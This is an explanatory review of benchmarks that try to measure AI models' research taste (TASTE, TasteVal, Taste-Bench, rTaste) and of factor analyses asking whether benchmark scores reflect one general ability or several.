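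Both faults are easy to correct. Wu and colleagues shuffled the order before testing five AI models, which then scored between 95% and 97%. These scores still weren't evidence of fine judgement, because most of the pairs were too easy. The experts had agreed unanimously on 247 of the 250, and every model got every book, brand and technology pair right. The models differed only on the visual pairs, where they scored 84–91%.

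These models did far better than those tested on TASTE, but the two sets of scores mostly reflect how the researchers chose their pairs. Taste matters most in close calls, where experts are also least likely to provide a reliable label. A benchmark that keeps only unanimous verdicts may therefore test whether a model can recognise obviously bad work. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that dropping contested pairs makes scores more stable but removes some of the most interesting cases.

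*What is Good?* (2026) describes a way to get known answers without asking experts to vote on each pair. The method takes five famous literary passages, makes them worse in one respect at a time, for example by simplifying the vocabulary, and checks whether a model's scores fall. This can expose a judge that lists a writer's voice among its criteria but doesn't lower its score when that voice is lost, though it can't test whether the judge would recognise a good passage that breaks the usual rules.

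### Is agreement with experts taste or conformity?

The best argument that expert agreement reflects real quality comes from the discussions in TASTE. Among confident preferences, partners who discussed a proposal agreed more afterward with a second pair who never heard the conversation. They wouldn't have done so just because they had talked each other into the same opinion. When Baig and colleagues instead averaged the partners' original scores, agreement was only 57%, compared with 68% after discussion. The samples are small, but the partners seem to have learned something about the proposals from each other.

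The transcripts give some idea of what they learned. Baig and colleagues used Fable 5 to classify the causes of 129 disagreements. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Correcting such mistakes should improve anyone's judgement. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, which an experiment could in principle settle. Only 21% came from giving different weights to importance, feasibility and novelty. If this classification is right, many disagreements about research proposals concern questions that have a right answer, and agreement between careful experts is some evidence of what that answer is.

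Agreement may also reflect conformity, since people can agree because they share the same habits. Baig and colleagues recruited all ten researchers through two organisations in one small field, and one researcher supplied the labels for 38 of the 92 pairs. In 16 pairs, most of the outside opinions went against the label, so a model could lose marks for siding with the majority. A model that always followed the outside majority, and guessed when there wasn't one, would score about 76%. Training could also build shared habits into a model. For instance, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) train evaluators on records of which work a field published and at what tier of journal.

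A model can also raise its score by learning about the judges instead of the work. When Baig and colleagues showed some models examples of how each researcher had scored other proposals, Kimi K3's accuracy rose from 59% to 66%. But the models' explanations often relied on crude rules about the researchers, such as that one usually gave a 3 and marked down projects that used a lot of artificial data. Such rules may help predict a colleague's reaction, but they don't help find better research.

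Some evidence suggests that predicting an expert's preferences and judging well are different tasks. In the main test, the models had to predict a named researcher's preference and set aside their own. When Baig and colleagues asked for the models' own opinions instead, Opus 5 agreed with the labels 62% of the time, up from 51% in the main test. Fable 5 stayed at 60%, and several other models did worse. For most models, the differences are within the margin of error. Still, extra reasoning generally helped less when models gave their own opinions, so Fable 5's gain from thinking longer may have come partly from understanding the researcher better.

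Experts can agree about a proposal for good reasons and still be wrong, because they have to predict how the work will turn out. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared research ideas from models and people after researchers had carried them out. According to Zhong and colleagues' summary, experts at first preferred the models' ideas, but this advantage narrowed once the ideas had been tried. If trying the ideas revealed problems that reviewers had missed, then the reviewers had overrated the models' ideas more than people's. Adding reviewers would not have removed an error they all shared, and a model that agreed perfectly with them would have made the same error.

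Agreement with experts measures both taste and conformity, in proportions that probably differ between fields. In AI safety research, many of the disagreements concern facts, and discussion seems to bring confident researchers closer to agreement, so matching the experts is reasonable evidence of taste. It is weaker evidence when judging the importance of questions in political science, where graders did not agree with each other.

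Scoring judgements by later results would avoid relying on opinion, but it takes a lot of work for whole research projects. Each proposal in TASTE is for a project that would take two people about four months. Carrying out all 50 would take one person about 33 years, and someone would still have to decide which results were worth having.

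## Can models choose the right next step before the outcome is known?

Scoring judgement by results is more practical when the decisions are small. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn had models choose one experiment at a time, see the result and choose again. *The Tasteful Agent* introduced Taste-Bench, which uses records of AI agents' finished work. Each question shows a record up to a point where the agent could have taken either of two directions, and a model has to pick the better one. The two benchmarks came out in September and October 2026, and their results suggest very different levels of taste in models.

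### How TasteVal works

Jaffe and Sherburn call the model under test the Researcher. It reads a problem, describes an experiment in words and later reads a report of the results, but it can't write or see any code. The Coder, which was Claude Opus 4.8 in every run, turns each description into a program and runs it. Two other models keep these roles separate. One rejects descriptions that contain code or are so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions. The other rejects reports in which the Coder interprets the results or suggests what to try next.

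The eight tasks come from AI development and include choosing pre-training data and modelling human preferences. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret so that solutions can't leak into training data, but they published a similar task they had decided not to use. In that task, the Researcher has about 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must pick 500 million of them to train a small language model. German has 1.21 billion tokens and Zulu only 12 million, yet every language counts equally towards the score. A sensible first experiment gives each language an equal share of about 55 million tokens, which means using the Zulu text between four and five times. The result is a baseline for judging later ideas, such as deleting cookie notices and spam.

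Each run has a budget of 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip. After an experiment, the Researcher sees a score on one dataset, but its final score comes from a second dataset that it never sees.

Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, many from leading AI companies and universities, and paid each to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two experts attempted each task with the same Coder and budget. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best attempt on each task became the expert baseline, so a model is compared with the best of about three experts.

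### Measuring taste in hours of computing

The *compute multiplier* is how many times less experimental computing a researcher needs than the expert to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and a model needs 20, then

compute multiplier = expert's hours / model's hours = 40 / 20 = 2

A multiplier of 2 means reaching the same result in half the time on the same chip. Each experiment in TasteVal can build on the one before, so this doesn't mean that a laboratory running many experiments at once would need only half as many chips.

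Two runs rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare the time each took to reach the worse of the two final scores. They count the worse run's whole budget, but only the hours the better run took to reach that score. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, has a multiplier of 0.07, which implies that the best expert could match o1's final result in about 7% of 40 hours, or less than three hours. Jaffe and Sherburn combine runs and tasks with a geometric mean, so a multiplier of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another average out to 1.

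Comparing a model directly with the expert works badly when the model is far better or worse. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare old models with GPT-4 and the newest ones with Claude Opus 5, then use models that fall in between to convert the results into expert units. This means the multipliers for the very best models are estimates based only indirectly on the human runs.

The multiplier also doesn't measure how far a model gets after passing the expert's best score. A separate score measures that from the final result, on a scale where a deliberately naive solution gets 0 and the expert gets 1.

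| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 0.31–1.09 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.21 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table clearly ahead of the experts. Its interval is wide because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multipliers often differ by a factor of ten or more between tasks. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, including computing, compared with $9,123 for a human run, so a model with an equal budget might do better.

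Keeping the Researcher away from the code could have held the models back, since people often notice things while programming. Jaffe and Sherburn checked this by having Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it only directed the Coder, so separating the roles seems to have made little difference.

### How fast the multiplier is growing

Until December 2025, the best models' compute multiplier doubled about every 14 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 5.0. It has also grown faster relative to general capability. It now doubles with every 4.6-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, whereas before it doubled with every 15.7-point rise.

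The final results have doubled every 14.6 months across the whole period, with no such acceleration. Both trends can be right, because progress on a task usually slows as a run goes on. Suppose an expert gets 95% of the way to a final score in 20 hours and spends the next 20 hours on the last 5%. A model that is only slightly better at every stage might reach the expert's final score in half the time, which would give it a multiplier of 2. Small improvements in quality around the expert's level can therefore produce large jumps in the multiplier. Some of the recent acceleration may come from models entering this range.

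Which trend matters more depends on what limits research. If laboratories have plenty of ideas and too few chips, saving hours is very valuable. Jaffe and Sherburn illustrate this with the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI might speed up its own development. When they replaced its assumption about taste with their recent trend, the share of simulations in which improving taste is enough to make progress accelerate by itself rose from 51% to 88%, and the median arrival of superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that skill at choosing problems, which TasteVal doesn't measure, improves as quickly as skill at choosing experiments.

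### What the models still do badly

Training the same system twice gives slightly different scores, so a small improvement may be luck. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts with the strongest runs first measured this variation and later ignored any single improvement smaller than it. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. It also tended to pack several training runs into one experiment, which made it less likely to abandon a bad idea partway through. Knowing when a result means something is part of taste, and the experts were better at this than Fable 5.1, even though its multiplier was higher than theirs.

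Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. An AI labeller with web access sorted 540 of the models' chosen solutions into four classes. *Tuned* solutions adjust a known recipe, *composed* ones combine known parts, *modified* ones change the structure of a part, and *invented* ones contain a part that is new to the literature. Runs with higher multipliers used more composed and modified solutions. None of the 540 solutions was invented, and neither was any of about 1,600 experiments from the best runs, including the failed ones.

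None of the experts' solutions were invented either, since 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. The result therefore doesn't show a gap between models and people. Forty hours on one chip may be too little time for invention, or these tasks may not reward it. The result does show that a model can beat experts on TasteVal by choosing well among known methods.

A bigger worry is that TasteVal's tasks come with a clear score. Real research often doesn't, so somebody has to work out how to tell whether an idea is helping. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks in which the Researcher knew that a hidden score existed but not how it was calculated, and got no scores during the task. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057.

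With only four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The lower figures also compare models that couldn't see the score with experts who could, and the experts might have slowed down just as much without it. But the models' behaviour makes the falls plausible. Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5 often looked for public data similar to what it guessed the hidden data would be. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and results on that part often predicted the final score poorly.

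### Forks in past runs

Taste-Bench tests models without any feedback. It draws on records of 2,677 attempts by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 agents at 517 software tasks and 1,132 attempts by older models at 47 AI research tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol searched these records for *forks*, points where an agent had two plausible directions and one turned out better.

Some forks come from parallel attempts. Two agents work on the same task in much the same way until they choose different approaches, and one passes the final tests while the other fails. Other forks come from detours, in which a single agent takes one approach, runs into a failure such as an error message, and then succeeds with another.

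In one task, an agent had to find the formula that turns five columns of numbers into a sixth. It had discovered that the sixth column was close to 1/X4, and that the difference was strongly related to another column, X3. It could then either apply the permitted functions, such as logarithm and cosine, to X3 or fit a straight line to it. The agent fitted the line, which failed, and later found that the missing piece was cos(X3). A sharp reader might have guessed this in advance, because the difference ranged from about 0.54 to 1, as cos(x) does when x is between 0 and 1.

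GPT-5.6 Sol proposed 4,657 forks, and 502 remained after its own rules and two filters that used four other models. In the first filter, the four models saw only the descriptions of the two directions. If all four picked the right one, the researchers dropped the question because the wording gave the answer away. In the second, the models saw the full record and the outcome, and the researchers kept a question only if all four agreed that the labelled direction was better.

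Two people reviewed a sample of 100 questions, some of which the filters had removed. When they saw a clear difference between the directions, they agreed with the label 170 times out of 172. They had already seen the outcomes, so their agreement supports the labels but doesn't measure how often a person would have chosen correctly in advance.

### What a score on Taste-Bench means

Each model answered every question twice, with the order of the two directions swapped, and got credit only if it was right both times. Random guessing would therefore score 25% on average, and always picking the first option would score zero. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest at 59.7%, just ahead of GPT-5.5 at 59.5%. These figures give equal weight to the 390 engineering forks and the 112 research forks. Sol had written the questions, which may have helped it.

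A model with a fixed preference on each question would score 50% even if its preferences were no better than coin tosses, so the 25% expected from guessing is a low baseline for judging a score of 59.7%. The leading models are nearly that consistent. Sol gave the same answer in both orders on 448 of the 502 questions, and it was right on 292 of them, or 65%.

Models did much worse when the evidence for the better direction came later. GPT-5.5 sorted the forks by how much an observer would have to see before the right choice became clear.

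| What makes the better choice clear | Forks | Average score of 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| A decisive fact already in the record | 158 | 62.3% |
| Several hints in the record | 219 | 42.9% |
| The first result after the fork | 56 | 31.5% |
| A further check or more work | 69 | 21.0% |

The average on the last group is below 25%, and luck isn't the obvious explanation. Sol scored 21.7% there. If it was about as consistent on these forks as on the others, it settled on the worse direction roughly two-thirds of the time, which suggests a bias toward the wrong answer.

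The way the researchers collected the forks probably explains much of this. Every detour begins with an agent choosing the worse direction, so that direction must have looked attractive to at least one capable model. The filter for wording also removed questions where the better direction was the obvious favourite. First impressions therefore tend to mislead on the remaining decisions. Taste-Bench is a demanding test of foresight, but its scores probably understate how well models choose in ordinary work.

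Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports a similar test with a different bias. It used 129 moments at which a human researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive detour. Several Claude models were given the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was also given the session's outcome, judged whether the model's step or the human's was better. It rated Opus 4.5's step better 51% of the time and the newer Mythos Preview's 64%. The selection of moments favoured the models because the human's choice was already known to be poor, so, as Anthropic acknowledges, this is not a like-for-like comparison with human judgement. The improvement between models is more informative, since both were tested on the same moments.

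### Is this taste or coding ability?

Taste-Bench seems to measure more than programming ability. Across 11 models, its scores had a correlation of 0.63 with scores on SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real software faults. Coding scores therefore account for about 40% of the variation in Taste-Bench scores (0.63² ≈ 0.40).

Some models ranked very differently on the two benchmarks. GPT-5.5 was eighth of the 11 models on SWE-bench Verified but second on Taste-Bench, while DeepSeek V4 Flash was fifth on SWE-bench Verified and tenth on Taste-Bench. The top four models on SWE-bench Verified were within 4.0 points of one another on that benchmark but 10.7 points apart on Taste-Bench. On Taste-Bench's engineering forks alone, where one would most expect a close match, the correlation with SWE-bench Verified was only 0.37.

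Eleven models are too few to settle the question, though. The 95% interval for the overall correlation runs from 0.04 to 0.89, so the two benchmarks could measure anything from almost unrelated abilities to almost the same one. Some models also ran with different reasoning settings on the two benchmarks, which would weaken the correlation even if both measured the same ability.

### Does more thinking help?

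If taste were just careful reasoning, models should choose better when they have more time to think. Researchers have varied reasoning effort on all three main taste tests, and the results differ.

| Test | Model | Least thinking | Most thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | Claude Opus 5 | 0.58 | 1.29 |
| Taste-Bench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 56.0% |
| Taste-Bench | GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.4% | 45.6% |
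| TASTE | Claude Fable 5 | 48% | 60% |

The Taste-Bench figures here count all 502 forks equally, which is why Sol's are below 59.7%. Sol's score fell by 0.2 points and that of Luna, a smaller model, rose slightly, but both changes could easily be chance. Both models wrote the most reasoning on the forks where the evidence lay furthest ahead, and they got those forks wrong most often. They seem to have recognised the hard decisions without being able to resolve them. *The Tasteful Agent* concludes that a larger reasoning budget does not improve taste, although it found that training can.

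That conclusion may be too general. With more reasoning effort, Luna's score on the 112 research forks rose from 43.8% to 54.5%, or about 12 more correct answers. This may be due to chance, since its engineering score and both of Sol's scores stayed flat, but it's possible that some models make better research decisions when they reason more. On TASTE, which tests how well models judge research proposals, only Fable 5 improved reliably with more effort.

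On TasteVal, by contrast, maximum effort more than doubled Opus 5's multiplier. Jaffe and Sherburn then pushed the model further with a scaffold called ReAct-Super-Think. A Researcher can normally wait while an experiment runs, but this scaffold made it keep working until the experiment finished or it had written 200,000 tokens. Opus 5 used the time to search the literature more widely, write down numerical predictions of its results, and list the conditions under which it would stop an experiment early.

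On the six tasks compared, Opus 5 was 1.38 times as efficient with forced thinking as at ordinary maximum effort, but cost 53% more in total. The interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra gain is uncertain. The rise from low to maximum effort is better evidence that thinking helps on TasteVal.

Two things may explain the contrast with Taste-Bench. TasteVal's budget counts only the computing hours that experiments use, so thinking doesn't use any of it, and thinking that rules out a useless experiment saves hours. Thinking can't save computing hours on Taste-Bench, because the model makes one choice and runs no experiments.

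TasteVal also gives models new results to think about. A prediction helps a researcher only if a result arrives to compare it with. In the hardest kind of Taste-Bench fork, the evidence that would settle which option is better doesn't exist yet, so a model that thinks for longer goes over the same record again.

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) supports this second explanation. In its experiment, language models predicted how much various changes to the training of a small model would improve it, and the researchers compared the predicted ranking with the real one. Raising one model's reasoning effort from lowest to highest increased the rank correlation only from 0.609 to 0.648. Keeping effort at its lowest and adding records of past experiments on the same system increased it to 0.892. Records improved the predictions of all 13 models tested,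 and the worst model with records (0.638) did better than the best model without them (0.621).

The records helped less when they came from other systems, raising the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 across five tests. Similar changes can have opposite effects in different settings. For example, a simple statistical method predicted that a variant of the Muon training technique would help a system named Nanochat, because similar changes had helped elsewhere. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. Claude Opus 5 correctly predicted this without records, so general knowledge matters too. Still, much of what looks like good taste in experiments seems to be knowledge of earlier results.

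### Why a model can beat experts on one test and trail them on another

The best models in TasteVal compare much better with experts than those in TASTE. They are also newer, but this probably explains little of the gap, because two models were tested on TASTE, Taste-Bench and TasteVal, and their results differ almost as much across the three.

| Model | TASTE (experts 77%) | Taste-Bench (guessing 25%) | TasteVal (best expert 1) |
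|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 55.5% | 1.29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 59.7% | 0.59 |

Opus 5 did no better than chance at predicting which research proposals an expert would prefer, but it roughly matched the best of several experts at choosing experiments, so the tests must measure different things.

Opus 5 leads on TasteVal and Sol on Taste-Bench, but this is too little evidence to establish a double dissociation between the two models. Sol's lead comes entirely from the engineering forks. On the research forks, which are closer to what TasteVal measures, Opus 5 was slightly ahead, by 64.3% to 62.5%.

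Feedback is probably the most important difference between the tests. The newest models proposed about 24 experiments in each TasteVal run and could use each result to decide what to try next. A poor choice wastes an hour or two, but a researcher who learns quickly from it can still finish first. TASTE and Taste-Bench allow only one choice. TasteVal therefore measures both foresight and the ability to learn from results, and a model could score well mainly by learning from results.

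Models can partly predict how experiments will turn out. Jaffe and Sherburn had them predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal runs, given the earlier experiments and their scores. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from assuming no change and the lowest error that Jaffe and Sherburn estimated was possible, given random variation. This much foresight can save a good deal of computing, because an agent makes many choices in a row and small improvements add up. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) found that a model dedicated to choosing which candidate programs to run let an agent match its usual 24-hour result in about 15 hours, or about 1.6 times as fast.

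The tests also differ in what they count as correct. TasteVal judges a choice by whether it leads to a better score on hidden data, while TASTE judges it by whether a particular researcher preferred it. A model that saw a real flaw the researcher had missed would do better on TasteVal and worse on TASTE. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) uses another standard, the direction that a paper's own authors recommended for future work. All eight models in that study sometimes preferred a different direction. Some of these preferences changed with the order of the options, which looks like a failure of judgement. Others were stable and may just be disagreements with the authors.

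Human scores also depend on the standard. On TASTE, shared habits can help experts agree with one another. On TasteVal, people had to find out what works, so strong opinions helped only when they were correct.

Finally, TasteVal gives models the problem to work on, so it measures what the post *TastyBench* calls "tactical taste", which is about how to solve a problem rather than which problem to choose. Judging the proposals in TASTE involves deciding whether a project is worth months of work, which no experiment of a few hours can determine.

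*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested models that had to find the question themselves. Six frontier models read seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, they proposed five small experiments, estimated the chance that each would pass a threshold they had set, and ranked the five by how worthwhile they were to pursue. Other models then ran all 415 experiments, and three AI auditors judged the results.

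The models' forecasts were more accurate than giving every experiment the same typical chance. Kanke scored them by the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, where 0 is perfect. The models scored 0.192, and the constant forecast scored 0.240. But a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the descriptions of the experiments did about as well, so the original model gained no measurable advantage from having searched the literature and designed the experiments.

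The models' rankings were less useful. A model's favourite experiment was also the auditors' favourite in 38% of cases, against 20% for a random pick. Picking the first experiment the model wrote down did about as well, so this agreement is not good evidence of taste. The first idea was usually an obvious one, and both the models and the auditors tended to rank obvious ideas highly.

Opus 5.5 led TasteVal with a multiplier of 2.30, against 1.60 for GPT-6 Astra, but its experiments in Kanke's study were less original. Reviewers judged that 10 of its 65 experiments went beyond the paper in a way that wasn't obvious, compared with 42 of Astra's 70. Skill at solving a given problem may therefore be a poor guide to what a model will do when it chooses its own. But originality isn't the same as quality, and the reviewers recommended a larger follow-up study more often for experiments by the two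 Claude models than for those by Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. All the reviewers were AI models, so it is still unknown whether human researchers would find Astra's unusual questions more valuable.

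## Do scores across many models show one ability or several?

Chance can strongly affect a comparison of a few models on two or three tests. Researchers can instead collect many models' scores on many tests and estimate the smallest number of abilities that could explain them. If reasoning, agency and taste always rise together, one number per model should predict all its scores. If they are separate, some models should score higher than predicted on one kind of test and lower on another.

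### How principal component analysis works

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation among models as possible. It then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

Suppose there are only two tests, mathematics and coding, scored on the same scale and with a positive correlation *r* between their scores. The first component is the sum of the two scores, which measures how good a model is overall. It captures (1 + *r*)/2 of the variation. The second component is the difference between the scores, which shows whether a model is better at mathematics or coding. It captures (1 − *r*)/2. If *r* is 0.8, the sum accounts for 90% of the variation and the difference for 10%. If *r* were 0, each would account for half, and the scores would show no general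 ability.

With many tests, some components will be larger than others even if the scores are random. Researchers therefore compare each component with the corresponding one from random data for the same number of models and tests, and keep only those that are clearly larger.

### One large component and a small one

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applied this method to benchmarks created since 2023. It included models with at least eight scores and estimated each missing score from the five most similar models.

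The first component captured about half the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly even. Among the benchmarks that mattered most, they ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics problems), with the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified at 0.23. A model scores high on this component by doing well across the benchmarks, so Epoch calls it "general capability".

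The second component was borderline significant, and the rest looked like noise. These benchmarks had the largest weights in the second component:

| Benchmark | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Tasks on a computer desktop | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Tasks on a computer desktop | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
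| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting physical events from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

The analyst at Epoch first read this as "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision", and perhaps bad at mathematics too. A colleague said the component was just Claude. The five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's: two versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5, Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The five that scored lowest were all OpenAI's: GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini, two versions of GPT-4o, and o4-mini.

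This is only a hint that agency can vary separately from reasoning. The negative end combines hard mathematics with video understanding, so it isn't a measure of reasoning. GPT-5 is also at that end, near GPT-4o-mini, a far weaker model, which suggests that the component reflects what each company chose to work on. GPT-5 could still be a good agent, because its low score means only that its strengths lay elsewhere relative to its overall level. Filling in missing scores from similar models may also have made the data look tidier than they are.

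Epoch AI has since published the correlations between individual benchmarks. The median rank correlation is 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch's methods note swaps the last two figures, probably by mistake, because Epoch also describes the correlations as nearly as high across categories as within them. Some pairs had only five models in common, so the individual correlations are rough.

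### Putting every model on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index takes the idea of a single general ability literally. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, then looked for the values that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

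A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On a benchmark with difficulty 140 and slope 0.1, the formula would predict scores of 27% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73% for GPT-5. Because the benchmarks overlap, the index can compare two models that never took the same test. Epoch AI now combines 41 benchmarks this way.

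The index predicts one aspect of agency well. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. Ho and colleagues found that index scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizon. Models that score well across tests tend to complete longer tasks, though test scores and time horizons have both risen over time, which may explain part of the correlation.

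Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can capture what a model can do. Some of the prediction errors are systematic. Several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* calculates separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 is better at mathematics than its other scores suggest. But Epoch scales all the indices to rise at the same overall pace, so they can't show whether mathematics has improved faster than software engineering.

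### One factor, three or four?

In 2023, researchers already disagreed about how many abilities the scores reflect. They mostly used factor analysis, a related method that looks for hidden abilities that could explain the correlations between scores and treats the rest of each score as specific to the test.

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors that together accounted for 82% of the variation in scores: comprehension, reasoning, and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) studied 591 models on 12 tests and found one general factor that accounted for 66% of the variation. In people, the general factor usually accounts for 40–50%.

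The two results are more similar than they appear. Ilić and Gignac also needed a smaller factor for knowledge and reading, and Burnell and colleagues' reasoning and comprehension factors correlated at 0.51. Neither study is decisive, because the three-factor model fitted its small sample poorly and several of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests were very similar to one another.

The number of factors also depends on which models and tests are included. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found that two factors were enough to describe a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, although only 23% of the possible scores were available. A method based on those two factors predicted scores hidden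 from it with a median error of 4.6 points.

The ADeLe Team, a group of researchers who evaluate AI systems, explains why the number of abilities found keeps changing. Factor analysis relies on differences between models, so it can't detect an ability that all models in a generation have or all lack. The group instead defines 18 capabilities in advance and rates how much of each a question demands.

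The case for a single ability is much weaker when the data include people as well as models. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as those in the ARC-AGI benchmark and score near chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models do the reverse. This is a double dissociation, so no single scale can rank people and models correctly on both tests. A 2026 extension of the Epoch index therefore gives every model and every group of people four scores: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and performance on older question-answering tests. These four scores predict held-out results much better than a single index does.

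The separate axis for agentic capabilities does not settle whether reasoning and agency are separate abilities. The data filled only 6% of the table, and without further assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis produced different axes. The runs agreed only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything, and that new releases in a model family usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, with the largest differences on the agentic axis.

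*AgentVQA* (2026), a benchmark of visual tasks for agents, adds some independent evidence. Its ranking of models had a correlation of 0.59 with their ranking on GPQA Diamond and 0.67 with their ranking on a test of visual reasoning. The correlation was higher, at 0.90, between the rankings of 12 models on its spatial planning tasks and on an interactive benchmark. Agent tests may measure something in common that question-and-answer tests miss, but these two tests were also both about space.

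### Why do scores rise together?

Epoch describes two worlds that could produce the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, each ability is separate and takes its own work to improve, but customers want models that can do everything, so developers improve them all at once.

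High correlations can't distinguish these worlds, because a shared trend over time is enough to produce them. Suppose a model's reasoning score is *T* + *A* and its agency score is *T* + *B*. *T* depends only on the release date and has a variance of 4 across all the models. *A* and *B* are unrelated to the date and to each other, and each has a variance of 1. Each score then has a variance of 4 + 1 = 5, and the two scores share only *T*, so their covariance is 4:

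correlation = 4 / √(5 × 5) = 0.8

Principal component analysis would find a "general ability" that accounts for 90% of the variation. But models released on the same date all have the same *T*, so the correlation among them is zero, and knowing which one reasons best does not help predict which is the best agent.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tested how much of the correlation between benchmark scores comes from models' release dates. For 19 models with scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding, the first component captured 90% of the variation. Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed only how far each model scored above or below the line. Release date accounted for 47–72% of the variation in each benchmark, but the first component still captured 77% of what was left, and the average correlation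 between benchmarks was 0.71. Release dates therefore explain part of the correlation, but probably not most of it.

Comparing only models from the same period is a more direct check, though it leaves very few models. Krakauer did this with four of the benchmarks:

| Period | Models | First component | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 – February 2023 | 3 | 79% | 0.72 |
| March 2023 – March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 0.90 |
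| April – September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 0.73 |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% | 0.43 |

Krakauer suggests that general ability began to split into separate abilities once reasoning models arrived in late 2024. That may be right, but a sample of four models is too small to establish it. Their scores can vary along at most three components, so the first component would capture more than a third of the variation even if the scores were random. By late 2024, models were also scoring close to the maximum on some of the benchmarks, which left little room for them to differ.

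Krakauer also removed the first component and correlated what remained of the scores. Graduate science and competition mathematics still went together, as did school arithmetic and coding, but the correlations between these two groups were negative. Removing the first component produces some negative correlation by itself, because that component is roughly an even average of the five scores. Each model's remainders must then add up to about zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test must be below it on another. With five tests, this alone makes the average correlation about −1/4, and Krakauer's was −0.24. The grouping may still be real, but the negative average is not evidence of a trade-off between reasoning and execution.

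Model size is another possible common cause, since larger models tend to do better at everything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) studied 19 reasoning and language tasks from a public leaderboard. After subtracting the score predicted from each model's size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

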